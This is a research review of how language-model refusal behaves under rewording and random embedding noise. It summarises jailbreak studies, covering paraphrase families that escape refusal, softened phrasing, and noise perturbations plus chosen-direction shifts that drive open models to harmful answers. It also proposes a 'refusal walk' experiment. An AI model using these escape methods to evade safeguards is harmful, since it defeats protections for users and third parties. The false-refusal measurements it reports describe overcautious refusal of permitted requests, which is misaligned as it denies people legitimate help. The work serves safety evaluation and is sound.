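*SAGE* is mainly about improving prompts automatically, and its landscape analysis reuses prompts from its optimization runs. It used DeepSeek-V3.1 on three tasks: translating descriptions of financial formulas into code (Formula), labelling financial terms (FiNER) and operating everyday apps through code (AppWorld). The correlations below come from the fitted semivariograms.

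| Task | Prompts | Range | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| AppWorld | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| FiNER | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

*SAGE* describes FiNER as smooth and Formula and AppWorld as rugged. But by the cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.2, all three are smooth at a distance of 0.1, and Formula and AppWorld become highly rugged at 0.3, so the labels mean little unless the distance is given. *SAGE*'s distances can't be compared with Hintze's because the two studies used different embedding models.

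The difference between FiNER and the other tasks is large, and truncated prompts don't explain it. Thirteen FiNER prompts were too long for the embedding model, which read only the first part of them, but leaving them out only moved the range from 0.66 to 0.64. The samples are small, though, and *SAGE*'s embeddings have 3,072 dimensions. *Sampling on Random Subspaces under Limited Data* (2026) warns that landscape estimates vary widely from sample to sample when there are few points in many dimensions.

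The prompts are also far from a random sample. Each one ranked in the top two at some point in a search, so bad prompts are missing, and later prompts are often revisions of earlier ones. Accuracy rose during each search while the wording changed, so prompts from the same stage would tend to be similar in wording and accuracy. This could make the landscape look smoother than it is.

### A design for a refusal walk

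No one appears to have published an autocorrelation of refusal. The closest work compares refused prompts with their neighbours but doesn't measure how the similarity fades with distance. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, do this for harmless paraphrases, and *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) does it for small changes to prompts that models refuse. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a mathematical model of repeated attacks, assumes an extremely rugged landscape.

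Such a study would be feasible with existing methods. It could start from 100 seed requests, with 50 harmful ones drawn from standard test sets and spread over several kinds of harm, and 50 harmless ones that share much of their vocabulary. Each kind of harm would need its own analysis, because copyright and self-harm requests behaved so differently in Larsen's tests. The study would need to keep requests that the model always refuses, even though they have no autocorrelation, because they have the broadest basins and the study is meant to measure breadth.

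The tested model should have open weights and no outside filters, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) should stay the same throughout. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models, and all of them refused more readily under system prompts that favored refusing than under ones that favored answering.

**The step rule.** The simplest way to take a step is to have a language model paraphrase the current prompt, but repeated paraphrases tend to cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models rewrite English sentences 15 times in a row, and found that each version resembled the one two steps earlier. Even when they told GPT-4o-mini to vary its grammar and syntax, versions two steps apart had an average edit distance of only 0.33, where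 0 means identical, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase. The cycle also persisted when they alternated between models or raised the temperature.

A refusal walk of this kind would keep returning to the same two clusters of wordings. The autocorrelation at even lags would stay high however long the walk went on, so the landscape would look smoother than it is. Wang and colleagues found that choosing randomly among several candidate paraphrases, instead of always taking the most probable one, weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning.

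A better solution is to build a pool of perhaps 200 paraphrases of each request before testing the model, link each one to its nearest neighbours, and have the walks follow the links. The model then has to answer each prompt only once per sample, however many walks pass through it, and the same data can be used for a semivariogram. The researcher has to check that the links connect the whole pool, or the walks may stall, as they seem to have done in Hintze's diverse set. *ndscape* (2026), which maps the ways to split a classification problem into a series of two-way choices, reports that its maps became connected at about 50 neighbours per point.

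Building a second pool for each request by a different method would show how much of the result comes from the sampling. For example, a language model could write one pool and people could write the other. If several models rank in the same order on both pools, the ranking probably reflects the models rather than the sampling.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* generates rewordings at three levels. The first keeps every entity, event and action, the second may drop one, and the third may drop any number. Only the first level is suitable for a pool of harmful prompts, because dropping an action can remove the harm.

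Each paraphrase then needs checking against the original request. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), two judge models both had to confirm that a rewording made the same request, with the same goal, targets, methods and level of detail. Changes in tone or framing were allowed. A similarity threshold would take less compute. Anonto and colleagues required an embedding similarity of at least 0.60 as one of several filters, but used alone, that threshold could let through paraphrases that no longer ask for anything harmful.

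The judges in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* also rated how explicit each wording was, from 1 to 10. A refusal study should collect the same ratings. If refusal probability falls along a walk while the intent stays the same, the ratings would show whether the model was responding to blunt language.

Sampling twenty answers per prompt at an ordinary temperature would be better than testing at temperature 0, which pushes nearly every refusal probability to 0 or 1 and so brings back the artificial roughness of labels. Temperature 0 would require the fewest answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single answer matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

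The researcher can then split each prompt's 20 answers into two halves and estimate the refusal probability from each half. The sampling errors in the two halves are independent, so the covariance between the two estimates across prompts estimates the true variance in refusal probability, without the sampling noise. Using this covariance as the denominator of the autocorrelation prevents the noise from making the landscape look more rugged than it is.

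This doesn't remove the judge's errors. Larsen found 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same answer five times at temperature 0, and the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of them. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature, so setting it to 0 should help.

With 100 requests, 200 paraphrases of each and 20 answers per paraphrase, the study would need 400,000 answers for each pool method on each model. That is nearly six times the 70,080 answers Larsen collected from four models, but still practical for a small open model.

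**The shuffled control.** The last step is to shuffle the refusal probabilities among the prompts in a pool, keeping the prompts and links fixed, and recalculate the autocorrelation. Shuffling removes any relation between position and refusal but keeps the overall refusal rate. *ndscape* used 999 shuffles for its own measure of spatial structure. If none of the 999 gives a value as high as the real one, the result would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times.

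The shuffling has to stay within one request's pool. Otherwise, differences in average refusal rate between requests would count as structure. The control also catches the misleading result for nearly flat walks. When a walk contains only one answer, almost every shuffle gives the same autocorrelation as the real order, so we can't use the autocorrelation to tell where the answer was.

### What the two pictures predict

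Most harmful pools will be flat or nearly flat if refusal forms broad basins, but refusals and answers will alternate within the same pool if refusal has thin boundaries.

| | Broad basin | Thin boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pools that the model refuses throughout | Most | Few |
| Average run of refusals from a harmful start | Often the whole walk | A few steps |
| Autocorrelation in pools where refusal varies | Well above the shuffled copies | Close to the shuffled copies |
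| Log-odds of refusal on the way to an answered prompt | Fall over several steps | Fall in one step |

These predictions apply to paraphrase-sized steps. A boundary that looks abrupt at that scale might look gradual with single-word edits, so it would be useful to add a pool of smaller edits.

The harmless starts are needed to rule out a model that only reacts to suspicious words. Such a model would also refuse harmless prompts, in long runs that continue while the suspicious word stays in the prompt. A model that detects harm would answer nearly all of the harmless pool. A model with thin boundaries would probably have false refusals scattered among its answers.

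Even a completely flat pool could miss rare failures. If the model refuses all 200 rewordings, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it answers fewer than about 1.5% of the rewordings that this method generates. Finding rarer failures would take a deliberate search.

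## What rewording a request does to refusal

A refusal walk would take many steps from a refused prompt, but several studies have taken only one. They reword a prompt that a model refuses and record whether the model still refuses. This shows how often refusal fails close to a refused prompt, and whether the failures are spread evenly across prompts or concentrated on a few.

### Twenty-five rewordings of each prompt

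The most direct study of this kind is Thomas Heverin's *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, from January 2026. It tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models that are now well behind the frontier. Heverin wrote prompts asking for harmful software or related text and kept those the model refused, 66 for GPT-4.1 and 65 for GPT-4o. Each prompt then got 25 rewordings of five kinds: giving the model a role, changing the scope of the request, adding limits, making it hypothetical, and making it more abstract. The rewordings did not depend on the model's earlier answers, so this was not a search for weak spots.

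Heverin coded the answers by hand. Partial compliance means the model declined but still gave some substantive information about the thing requested. Full compliance means it supplied the thing itself, or enough detail to make it. Both count as an escape from refusal.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Answers coded | 1,649 | 1,625 |
| Refusal | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Partial compliance | 1.7% | 1.0% |
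| Full compliance | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Prompts with at least one escape | 31.8% | 27.7% |

Heverin concludes that tests with a single wording overestimate safety, because nearly a third of the refused prompts had a similar wording that escaped refusal. That is a fair reading of the last row, but that row is also much lower than the escape rates would suggest.

### Escapes cluster on a minority of prompts

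Suppose every rewording had the same chance $e$ of an escape, whichever prompt it came from. The share of prompts with at least one escape in 25 tries would be

$$1 - (1 - e)^{25}$$

With $e = 0.0528$ for GPT-4.1 and $e = 0.0437$ for GPT-4o, this gives 74% and 67%. The real shares are less than half of those, so the escapes must cluster on certain prompts. GPT-4.1 had 87 escapes on 21 prompts, or about four each. Scattered at random, they would have landed on about 49 prompts, averaging fewer than two each. GPT-4.1 refused all 25 rewordings of the other 45 prompts.

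We can use the overall escape rate and the share of prompts with no escape to estimate the correlation between the labels of two rewordings of the same prompt. Suppose each prompt has its own escape probability, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that set its shape. The correlation is then $1/(\alpha + \beta + 1)$. For GPT-4.1, $\alpha = 0.16$ and $\beta = 2.84$ reproduce both the escape rate and the share of prompts with no escape, which gives a correlation of 0.25. The correlation for GPT-4o is almost the same.

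A correlation of 0.25 is low, but each rewording's label is based on a single answer, which makes a landscape look rougher than it is. The correlation between the underlying refusal probabilities is probably higher. Some of the correlation also reflects differences in what the prompts ask for, just as pooling two topics creates correlation between prompts on the same topic.

For most of these prompts, refusal seems to hold across a fairly broad range of rewordings, while for a minority, some rewordings escape it. Even the soft prompts were still refused in about five out of six rewordings. With only 25 tries, a prompt with no escapes could still have an escape rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence.

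Heverin summarises the mix of outcomes around a prompt with refusal boundary entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where the $p_i$ are the shares of refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. It is 0 when all the answers are of one kind and 1.58 when the three kinds are equally common. One full answer among 24 refusals gives 0.24, and five among 20 give 0.72. The median across prompts was zero for both models, which had to be the case because more than half the prompts had no escape.

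Entropy measures how mixed the answers are, not how safe they are, so a prompt with 24 full answers and one refusal also scores 0.24. Pooling all of a model's answers, which gives an entropy of 0.346 for GPT-4.1 and 0.293 for GPT-4o, hides the clustering. The result would be the same if every prompt had a 5% escape rate or if one prompt in 20 always escaped. Heverin takes GPT-4o's lower entropy as a sign of tighter refusal, but the two models' refusal rates differ by only about 1.2 standard errors, before allowing for the clustering.

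### What the request is for

Heverin attributes the soft prompts to differences in the content requested. For GPT-4.1, 24.0% of the reworded requests for ransomware text, such as ransom notes, led to an escape, compared with 9.3% for keylogger code and none for malware code. The corresponding rates for GPT-4o were 16.0%, 6.7% and zero. The family of rewording seemed to matter much less. Its association with the outcome, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09 for GPT-4.1 and 0.08 for GPT-4o.

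I think both halves of that comparison are weaker than they look.

Cramér's V can't come near 1 when about 95% of the outcomes are the same. If each family supplied five of the 25 rewordings and every escape came from a single family, V would be only about 0.3. The rates for different requests may also rest on very few prompts. With 25 rewordings per prompt, a single ransomware prompt would produce rates of 24.0% and 16.0% if six rewordings escaped refusal on one model and four on the other.

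*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Jordan tested models that were current in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The prompts came from public test sets, and each was one that a model had refused on some tries and answered on others. Most of them asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. A language model rewrote these to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and 265 rewrites passed Jordan's checks. The tested models answered 263 of them on all four tries, compared with about 29 expected if rewriting had made no difference.

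These prompts were already close to the refusal boundary, and none came from the most harmful test sets. Jordan also had no control group of rewrites that still asked for usable content, so some of the effect could come from smoother wording. Still, the effect is very large and in the desired direction, since a model that refuses instructions but gives an explanation is responding to a difference in potential harm.

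### Escapes that are correct, and escapes that are chance

Some of Heverin's escapes are doubtful for the same reason. Two of the five families, the added limits and the more abstract requests, are requests for less harmful output than the original. If a model refuses to write ransomware but describes in general terms how ransomware affects a hospital, it has probably done the right thing. The objection applies most clearly to partial compliance, which makes up 28 of GPT-4.1's 87 escapes and 16 of GPT-4o's 71. It applies less easily to full compliance, at least if the coding followed Heverin's definition.

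*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* addresses this objection by grading each answer against the original request rather than the softer wording that produced it. Of 647 requests, Gemma-4-31B refused 344 on every try in a blunt wording but answered each of them at least once in a softer one. For 86% of the 344, two independent graders both rated at least one answer harmful, so most of this model's changes from refusing to answering were real failures.

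That is a far higher failure rate than Heverin's, partly because one answer in eight tries counted as a failure. The rewordings also all moved towards less explicit language, while Heverin's went in several directions, and a basin can be broad in most directions but narrow in one. Grammatical form may be another narrow direction, since Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) found in *Question, Then Affirm* that an open model refused harmful claims less often when they were phrased as questions than as statements.

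Chance could also account for some of Heverin's escapes, because each comes from a single answer. In Larsen's tests, which changed no wording, 17.8% of the prompts got both refusals and compliance if partial answers count as compliance, as they do in Heverin's study. Larsen's models were much smaller and the temperature varied, so one can't simply subtract this figure from Heverin's 28% to 32%. But it is large enough that sampling could explain a good part of Heverin's result. Sending each original prompt 25 times, alongside its 25 rewordings, would have shown how much.

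Newer models seem more consistent when given the same prompt repeatedly. Jordan sent refused prompts four more times to each of six models, leaving out the most harmful test sets. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 15.0% of those prompts got mixed results. Larsen ran each prompt five times at temperature 1.0, and 12.6% to 23.6% got mixed labels. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because Jordan counted an answer only when two judges agreed on it, while Larsen treated partial answers as a separate label.

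### Paraphrases of harmless requests

Models can also be inconsistent on harmless requests, answering one wording and refusing another. Anonto and colleagues built a corpus called ParaGuard to measure this. They took 2,000 prompts from public test sets for false refusal and generated five paraphrases of each, about 10,000 prompts in total. Filters removed paraphrases that strayed too far from the original meaning or barely changed the wording. Another filter kept only prompts with a moderate risk score, so the corpus leaves out obviously safe requests.

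For each refused prompt $r$, they find the five most similar prompts that the model answered. They then score each pair, where $a$ is the answered prompt:

$$CS(a,r) = 0.4\,D + 0.1\,S + 0.5\,P$$

$D$ is the average distance between the embeddings of the two prompts' tokens. $S$ is the average difference in the probabilities the model gives those tokens. $P$ is the difference in perplexity (how poorly the model predicts a text), rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A prompt's confusion index is the average over its five pairs. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and confusion depth is the standard deviation of the index.

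Two small open models show why Anonto and colleagues wanted more than a refusal rate.

| | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals | 4.65% | 4.66% |
| Average confusion index | 0.737 | 0.670 |
| Confusion depth | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| Confusion rate | 40.9% | 0.4% |

The two models refuse equally often, but their confusion rates differ by a factor of about 100. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen3's refusals are far more consistent.

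Much of the hundredfold difference comes from the choice of cut-off. Both models' average scores are just below 0.75, so a modest difference between them puts many of Mistral's prompts above the cut-off and almost none of Qwen3's. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 0.65 would give confusion rates of about 99% for Mistral and 72% for Qwen3. The averages differ by about two standard deviations, and "a hundredfold difference in consistency" is a poor description of that gap.

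It is also doubtful that the index measures inconsistency. It rises as the refused prompt's tokens become less like those of its answered neighbours, but a refusal is most inconsistent when the model answers a nearly identical prompt. If a model refused a prompt and answered five copies that each differed by a comma, the index would be close to zero. The five neighbours can also come from anywhere in the corpus, so they may not be paraphrases of the refused prompt.

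A breakdown of Mistral's refusals supports the same conclusion. The confusion rate was 59.4% for low-risk paraphrases that shared much of their spelling with the original, 27.3% for low-risk paraphrases that shared little, and 27.8% for risky paraphrases that shared little. Anonto and colleagues interpret the gap between the first and last groups as a sign that refusals of risky wording are more coherent, but the difference seems to follow the spelling and not the risk. The groups are also very small, since the rates work out to 19 of 32 refusals, 3 of 11 and 5 of 18.

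ParaGuard would allow a simpler test: counting how many sets of six versions (the original and its paraphrases) contain at least one refusal. If Mistral's refusals fell at random, about 25% of the sets would contain one or more. If they depended only on meaning, the model would refuse all six versions in a set or none, and the figure would be about 4.7%. The same calculation showed the clustering in Heverin's data, and it needs no embeddings or cut-off.

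### Personas, answer formats and earlier turns

A prompt can also change while the request stays the same. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 open models to label texts as a particular kind of person would, such as a Muslim person or a woman. They used 15 of these personas, three tasks, three phrasings and three answer formats, which ranged from an open question to an instruction to pick one of the given labels.

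The choice of model affected refusal most, followed by the task, the persona and finally the wording and format of the prompt. Models refused 14.7% of requests to rate how offensive a text was and 1.4% of requests to judge whether one sentence followed from another. On the offensiveness task, the rate fell from 87.4% for Llama 2 13B to 0.1% for the later Llama 3.2 3B, while Gemma's rose from 0.2% for the first 7B model to 13.2% for Gemma 2 9B. Personas had less effect in most of the newer models, but not in Gemma 2.

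Some of these refusals are debatable, since a model may have good reason not to guess what a Black person would find offensive. The ranking also understates the effect of format, because it averages over models that react to format in opposite ways. Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7% of the offensiveness prompts in the open format and 13.2% across all three formats. If each format had an equal share of the prompts, nearly all of its refusals came from the open format. The same is true of Qwen1.5 32B, which refused 52.0% in the open format and 17.3% overall. Llama 2 13B refused 74.3% in the open format and 87.4% overall, so it must have refused more often in the strict formats.

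Without a persona, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen1.5 32B refused almost nothing on this task. They falsely refused only when the prompt had both a persona and an open format. A study that varied only the phrasing could therefore have found no refusals, or found them everywhere, depending on the persona and format it used.

Earlier turns of a conversation also affect refusal. Jordan wrote 60 questions that asked for a critical opinion about a class of real institutions. All nine models Jordan tested were less likely to answer these questions after first answering a harmless factual question on the same topic, with drops ranging from 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. The final question was worded the same with or without the earlier exchange, so a point in prompt space has to include the whole conversation.

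### How much depends on the individual prompt

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein design, with five answers to each prompt. The prompts come in 47 sets of three, each posing the same kind of task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model.

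By one of the paper's estimates, the identity of the prompt explains only about 2% of the variation in refusal. Another of its estimates implies a larger share. A model of the log-odds of refusal gave a variance of 0.85 between prompts and 2.70 between language models. A logistic model also assigns a variance of $\pi^2/3$, or 3.29, to chance. On the log-odds scale, prompts therefore account for about 12% of the total variance and language models for about 39%.

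Neither estimate measures how much the prompt affects any one model's refusals. Averaging over models cancels out their opposing tendencies, and DeepSeek R1's refusals were negatively correlated with those of all four Anthropic models tested. The log-odds model also accounts for the task and the level of risk separately, so its 0.85 covers only the remaining differences between prompts.

Within a single model, the prompt can almost entirely determine whether the model refuses. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 disagreed on only 6 of 703 matched answers, even though the temperature was 0.7. If many prompts had a refusal probability near 0.5, the two models would have disagreed on about half the answers to those prompts. Nearly every prompt must therefore have had a refusal probability close to 0 or 1 on both models. The next version, Opus 4.7, refused every prompt that Opus 4.6 had refused and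 23 more, 21 of which were about harmless proteins. This suggests that the whole refusal boundary had moved outwards.

This sharpness may come from a filter rather than the model. The judges attributed 99.8% of the Anthropic models' refusals to safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues think fits a small set of standard refusals better than case-by-case reasoning. They also tested 36 of the prompts with four other system prompts. The overall refusal rates of the two Anthropic models they tested changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three other companies' models changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mostly when the system prompt told the model to refuse if in doubt. A filter that ignores the system prompt would produce the same contrast.

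## Random noise and the distance to the refusal boundary

Random noise has a definite size, unlike a paraphrase, so researchers can use it to estimate what rewording studies can't show, which is how far a refused prompt is from the refusal boundary. Before processing a prompt, a model converts each token into an input embedding, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can add a small random amount to each number and check whether the model still refuses. If the refusal boundary has a simple shape, they can calculate its distance from the prompt based on how often the model fails to refuse.

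### From a failure rate to a distance

Suppose the boundary near a prompt is flat and lies at distance $d$, and the noise in each coordinate is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the prompt across, and that part is also Gaussian with standard deviation $s$. The chance of crossing is therefore

$$\Phi(-d/s)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. A failure rate of 1% puts the boundary $2.33s$ away.

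The noise is typically much longer than the distance to the refusal boundary. In $n$ dimensions its typical length is $s\sqrt{n}$, which is $64s$ for an embedding of 4,096 numbers. The boundary is thus 27 times closer to the prompt than a typical noisy copy is, even though the model refuses 99% of those copies. For a prompt of 20 tokens, with noise on all 81,920 numbers, it is 123 times closer. A model can therefore keep refusing after most large random steps, even when a much smaller step in one particular direction would cross the boundary.

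This argument comes from research on image recognition. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) used it to explain why tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture can fool a classifier that handles random noise well. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) had already proved a more general version. For an input with $n$ dimensions, the boundary is about $\sqrt{n}$ times as far away in a random direction as it is in the closest direction. Searching within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions reduces that factor to about $\sqrt{n/m}$. For example, searching 1% of the dimensions is enough to find a crossing only about ten times as far away as the nearest one.

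All of this depends on the boundary being nearly flat. If the refusal basin were a ball centred on the prompt, the boundary would be equally far away in every direction. In high dimensions, noisy copies made at the same noise level all lie at almost the same distance from the prompt, so hardly any would leave the ball until the noise reached a certain size, and then nearly all would. The proof by Fawzi and colleagues allows very little curvature. In 4,096 dimensions, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 20,000 times its distance from the prompt. Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on several image classifiers by comparing the noise level that caused 1% errors with the distance to the nearest error they could find. The formula was close for most images, but it failed for a digit classifier trained to resist small changes.

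If 1% of the noisy copies of a prompt fall in a compliance region, at least half of all the noisy copies are within $2.33s$ of that region, whatever the region's shape. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. The bound applies to the noisy copies, not to the original prompt.

It also applies only to embeddings, not text. Most points in embedding space don't correspond to any sequence of tokens, so a user who can only type may be unable to reach a nearby crossing of the refusal boundary.

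### Testing flatness on refusal

The best data for testing these ideas on refusal come from *Escaping Alignment*, by Marco Biroli of the University of Chicago. In one experiment, Biroli gave 100 harmful prompts to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, at six noise levels. A judge model, Granite Guardian, classified the answers as harmful or not. The last column below shows the predictions for a flat boundary whose distance is set to match the first row.

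| Noise level (lowest = 1) | Median rate of flagged answers | Flat boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.25 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 1.6 | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| 2.5 | 3.2% | 10.8% |
| 3.2 | 3.9% | 16.5% |

The flat formula works well up to a noise level of about 1.6. The measured rate then levels off, which Biroli attributes to noise destroying so much of the prompt that the answers lose coherence. The agreement is only rough evidence, because the first rate has only one significant digit and the values are medians over prompts with different boundaries.

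Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct doesn't fit the formula. Its median rate went from 0 to 18% when the noise grew by only 31%. A flat boundary that gives 18% at the higher noise level would give 12% at the lower one. The sudden jump is closer to what a ball-shaped boundary would produce, so this model's refusal basin may curve around the prompt and have no especially thin side.

Biroli also tested directly for a thin direction in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 120 noisy prompts (four noisy copies of each of 30 requests) and shifting the noise by less than 2% of its length. The rate of flagged answers was 5.6% without a shift and 5.8% after a shift in a random direction. A shift of the same size in a chosen direction raised the rate to 38.1%, and the opposite shift lowered it to 1.3%. With a stricter judge, the chosen shift raised the rate from 0.7% to 1.8%.

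So the model does have a sensitive direction, as the geometry predicts, but the boundary is not sharp. The shift was four standard deviations of the noise in one direction. If the boundary were sharp and flat, a shift of that size straight towards it would have moved about 99% of the prompts across.

Random noise can also overcome refusal without any chosen direction. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on 100 harmful prompts. Without noise, the share of prompts that got at least one harmful answer in 20 tries ranged from 8% to 99% across the models. With noise, every model eventually answered every prompt, typically within 20 tries. A success rate of one in 20 would put a flat boundary about $1.6s$ away, which is short compared with the length of the noise. But the noise level differed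 between models, so this distance can't be used to compare them.

### A model with barriers

The main aim of *Escaping Alignment* is to predict how failures accumulate when someone tries many random perturbations. It borrows its central formula from chemistry, where the chance that a molecule crosses an energy barrier falls exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the temperature. The chance that one answer is harmful is

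$$p = e^{-\alpha - \eta/T}$$

with a maximum of 1. Here $T$ is the sampling temperature. Each prompt has its own base barrier $\alpha$, which stays the same for all perturbations of that prompt. Each perturbation adds a second barrier $\eta$, drawn at random from an exponential distribution with mean $1/\beta$. A prompt with a small $\beta$ usually gets high extra barriers, but an occasional perturbation has an $\eta$ near 0 and leaves only the base barrier.

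Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary from prompt to prompt. Biroli assumes that $\alpha$ and $\ln\beta$ follow a joint bell curve, which has five parameters: the mean and spread of each variable, and the correlation between them.

Averaging $p$ over perturbations gives a prompt's success rate per random try,

$$q = e^{-\alpha}\,\frac{\beta T}{1 + \beta T}$$

and Biroli calls $E = -\ln q$ the effective barrier. An effective barrier of 3 corresponds to a success rate of about 5%, and one of 4.6 to about 1%.

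Biroli fitted the five parameters to five open models with 3 to 9 billion weights. For the two Qwen2.5-Instruct models, the data were 400 harmful prompts with 100 perturbations each and 300 answers per perturbation, or 12 million answers per model. The other three had 100 prompts and far fewer answers. The fitted parameters are those that make all the observed counts most probable, including the counts for prompts that never got a harmful answer, because leaving those prompts out would make a model look weaker than it is.

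The ceiling in this table is the rate for a perturbation that adds no barrier, calculated as $e^{-\alpha}$ at the mean $\alpha$. The typical rate is $e^{-E}$ at the mean $E$.

| Model | Ceiling | Typical rate | Mean $E$ | Spread of $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained only) | 57% | 49% | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12% | 1.2% | 4.40 | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16% | 4.6% | 3.07 | 0.55 |
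| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63% | 6.4% | 2.75 | 1.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 7% | 4.8% | 3.03 | 0.69 |

Llama and Gemma have similar typical rates of harmful answers under noise, but Llama's rate varies much more from one perturbation to another. According to the fitted values, 56% of perturbations of a typical prompt leave Llama with less than a 1% chance of a harmful answer, while others raise the chance to as much as 63%. On Gemma, fewer than 1% of perturbations give a chance below 1%, and none gives a chance above 7%.

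### One model worked through

The fitted means for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct are 1.81 for $\alpha$ and −0.90 for $\ln\beta$. The ceiling for a typical prompt at $T = 1$ is $e^{-1.81}$, or 16%. Since $\beta = e^{-0.90} = 0.41$, the average perturbation multiplies the ceiling by $0.41/1.41$, or 0.29. The success rate per try is therefore 4.7%, and the effective barrier is $-\ln 0.047$, or about 3.05. This is close to the 3.07 in the table, which also accounts for the spread between prompts.

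The rate of harmful answers varies widely around that average. About 18% of perturbations have a rate above 10%, while 32% have a rate below 1%. The chance that 100 answers include no harmful one is therefore 0.8% if each answer comes from a different perturbation, but 28% if they all come from the same one, because that perturbation may have a high barrier. A tester who samples a single perturbation many times could easily mistake a locally safe spot for a safe region.

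These percentages show how often Granite Guardian flagged an answer, but the flagged answers were often not harmful. Biroli read 500 answers without seeing the judges' labels and estimated that 14% of the answers flagged by Granite were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge, the HarmBench classifier. When the HarmBench classifier judges the same answers, the mean effective barrier is 6.53, which corresponds to a rate of 0.15%.

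The stricter judge isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Of 96 answers that neither judge flagged, Biroli considered three harmful. Nearly all the answers fall in this group, so if three in 96 is representative, about 3.7% of all answers were harmful and the two judges missed most of them. An estimate based on three answers is very uncertain. Still, it means the real barrier could be near 3 after all, though based on different answers from the ones Granite flagged.

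### How failures accumulate over many tries

If each random try on a prompt has probability $q$ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting none in $N$ tries is $(1-q)^N$, which falls exponentially. The average over many prompts falls more slowly, because the prompts with high $q$ soon drop out and those with low $q$ remain. If half the prompts have $q = 0.05$ and half have $q = 0.001$, 46% have produced no harmful answer after 100 tries and 18% after 1,000, and nearly all of these come from the half with the lower $q$.

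The shape of the average curve therefore depends on how many prompts have a success rate close to zero.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from Hughes and colleagues, who had made many random changes to the text of 159 harmful prompts. For most of the models, the share of prompts still refused after $N$ tries roughly followed a power law, $aN^{-b}$, once it was small. If $b = 0.5$, halving that share always takes four times as many tries.

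Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this happens only if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to $q^{b-1}$. Llama 3 8B was an exception, and its survivors fell faster than any power law. It answered every prompt within the allowed number of tries, so no nearly impossible prompts slowed the decline.

**Beta-distributed difficulty.** Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. The surviving share is then approximately

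$$\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers. This is a power law whose exponent comes from the spread of difficulty. The beta distribution that reproduced Heverin's results for GPT-4.1 has $a = 0.16$. If it also held for more rewordings, the share of prompts with no escape would go from 68% after 25 rewordings to 38% after 1,000.

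Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per prompt to predict the attack success rate after 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each prompt's observed success rate as exact, was off by 12.04 points, largely because it assumes that a prompt with no success in 100 tries will never have one.

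The remaining errors are mostly underestimates, with nine of the 12 predictions too low, two too high and one exact. For random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, the prediction was 82.5% and the result was 88.6% with one of the judges. Predictions would tend to be too low if the surviving share fell increasingly faster than a fixed power law.

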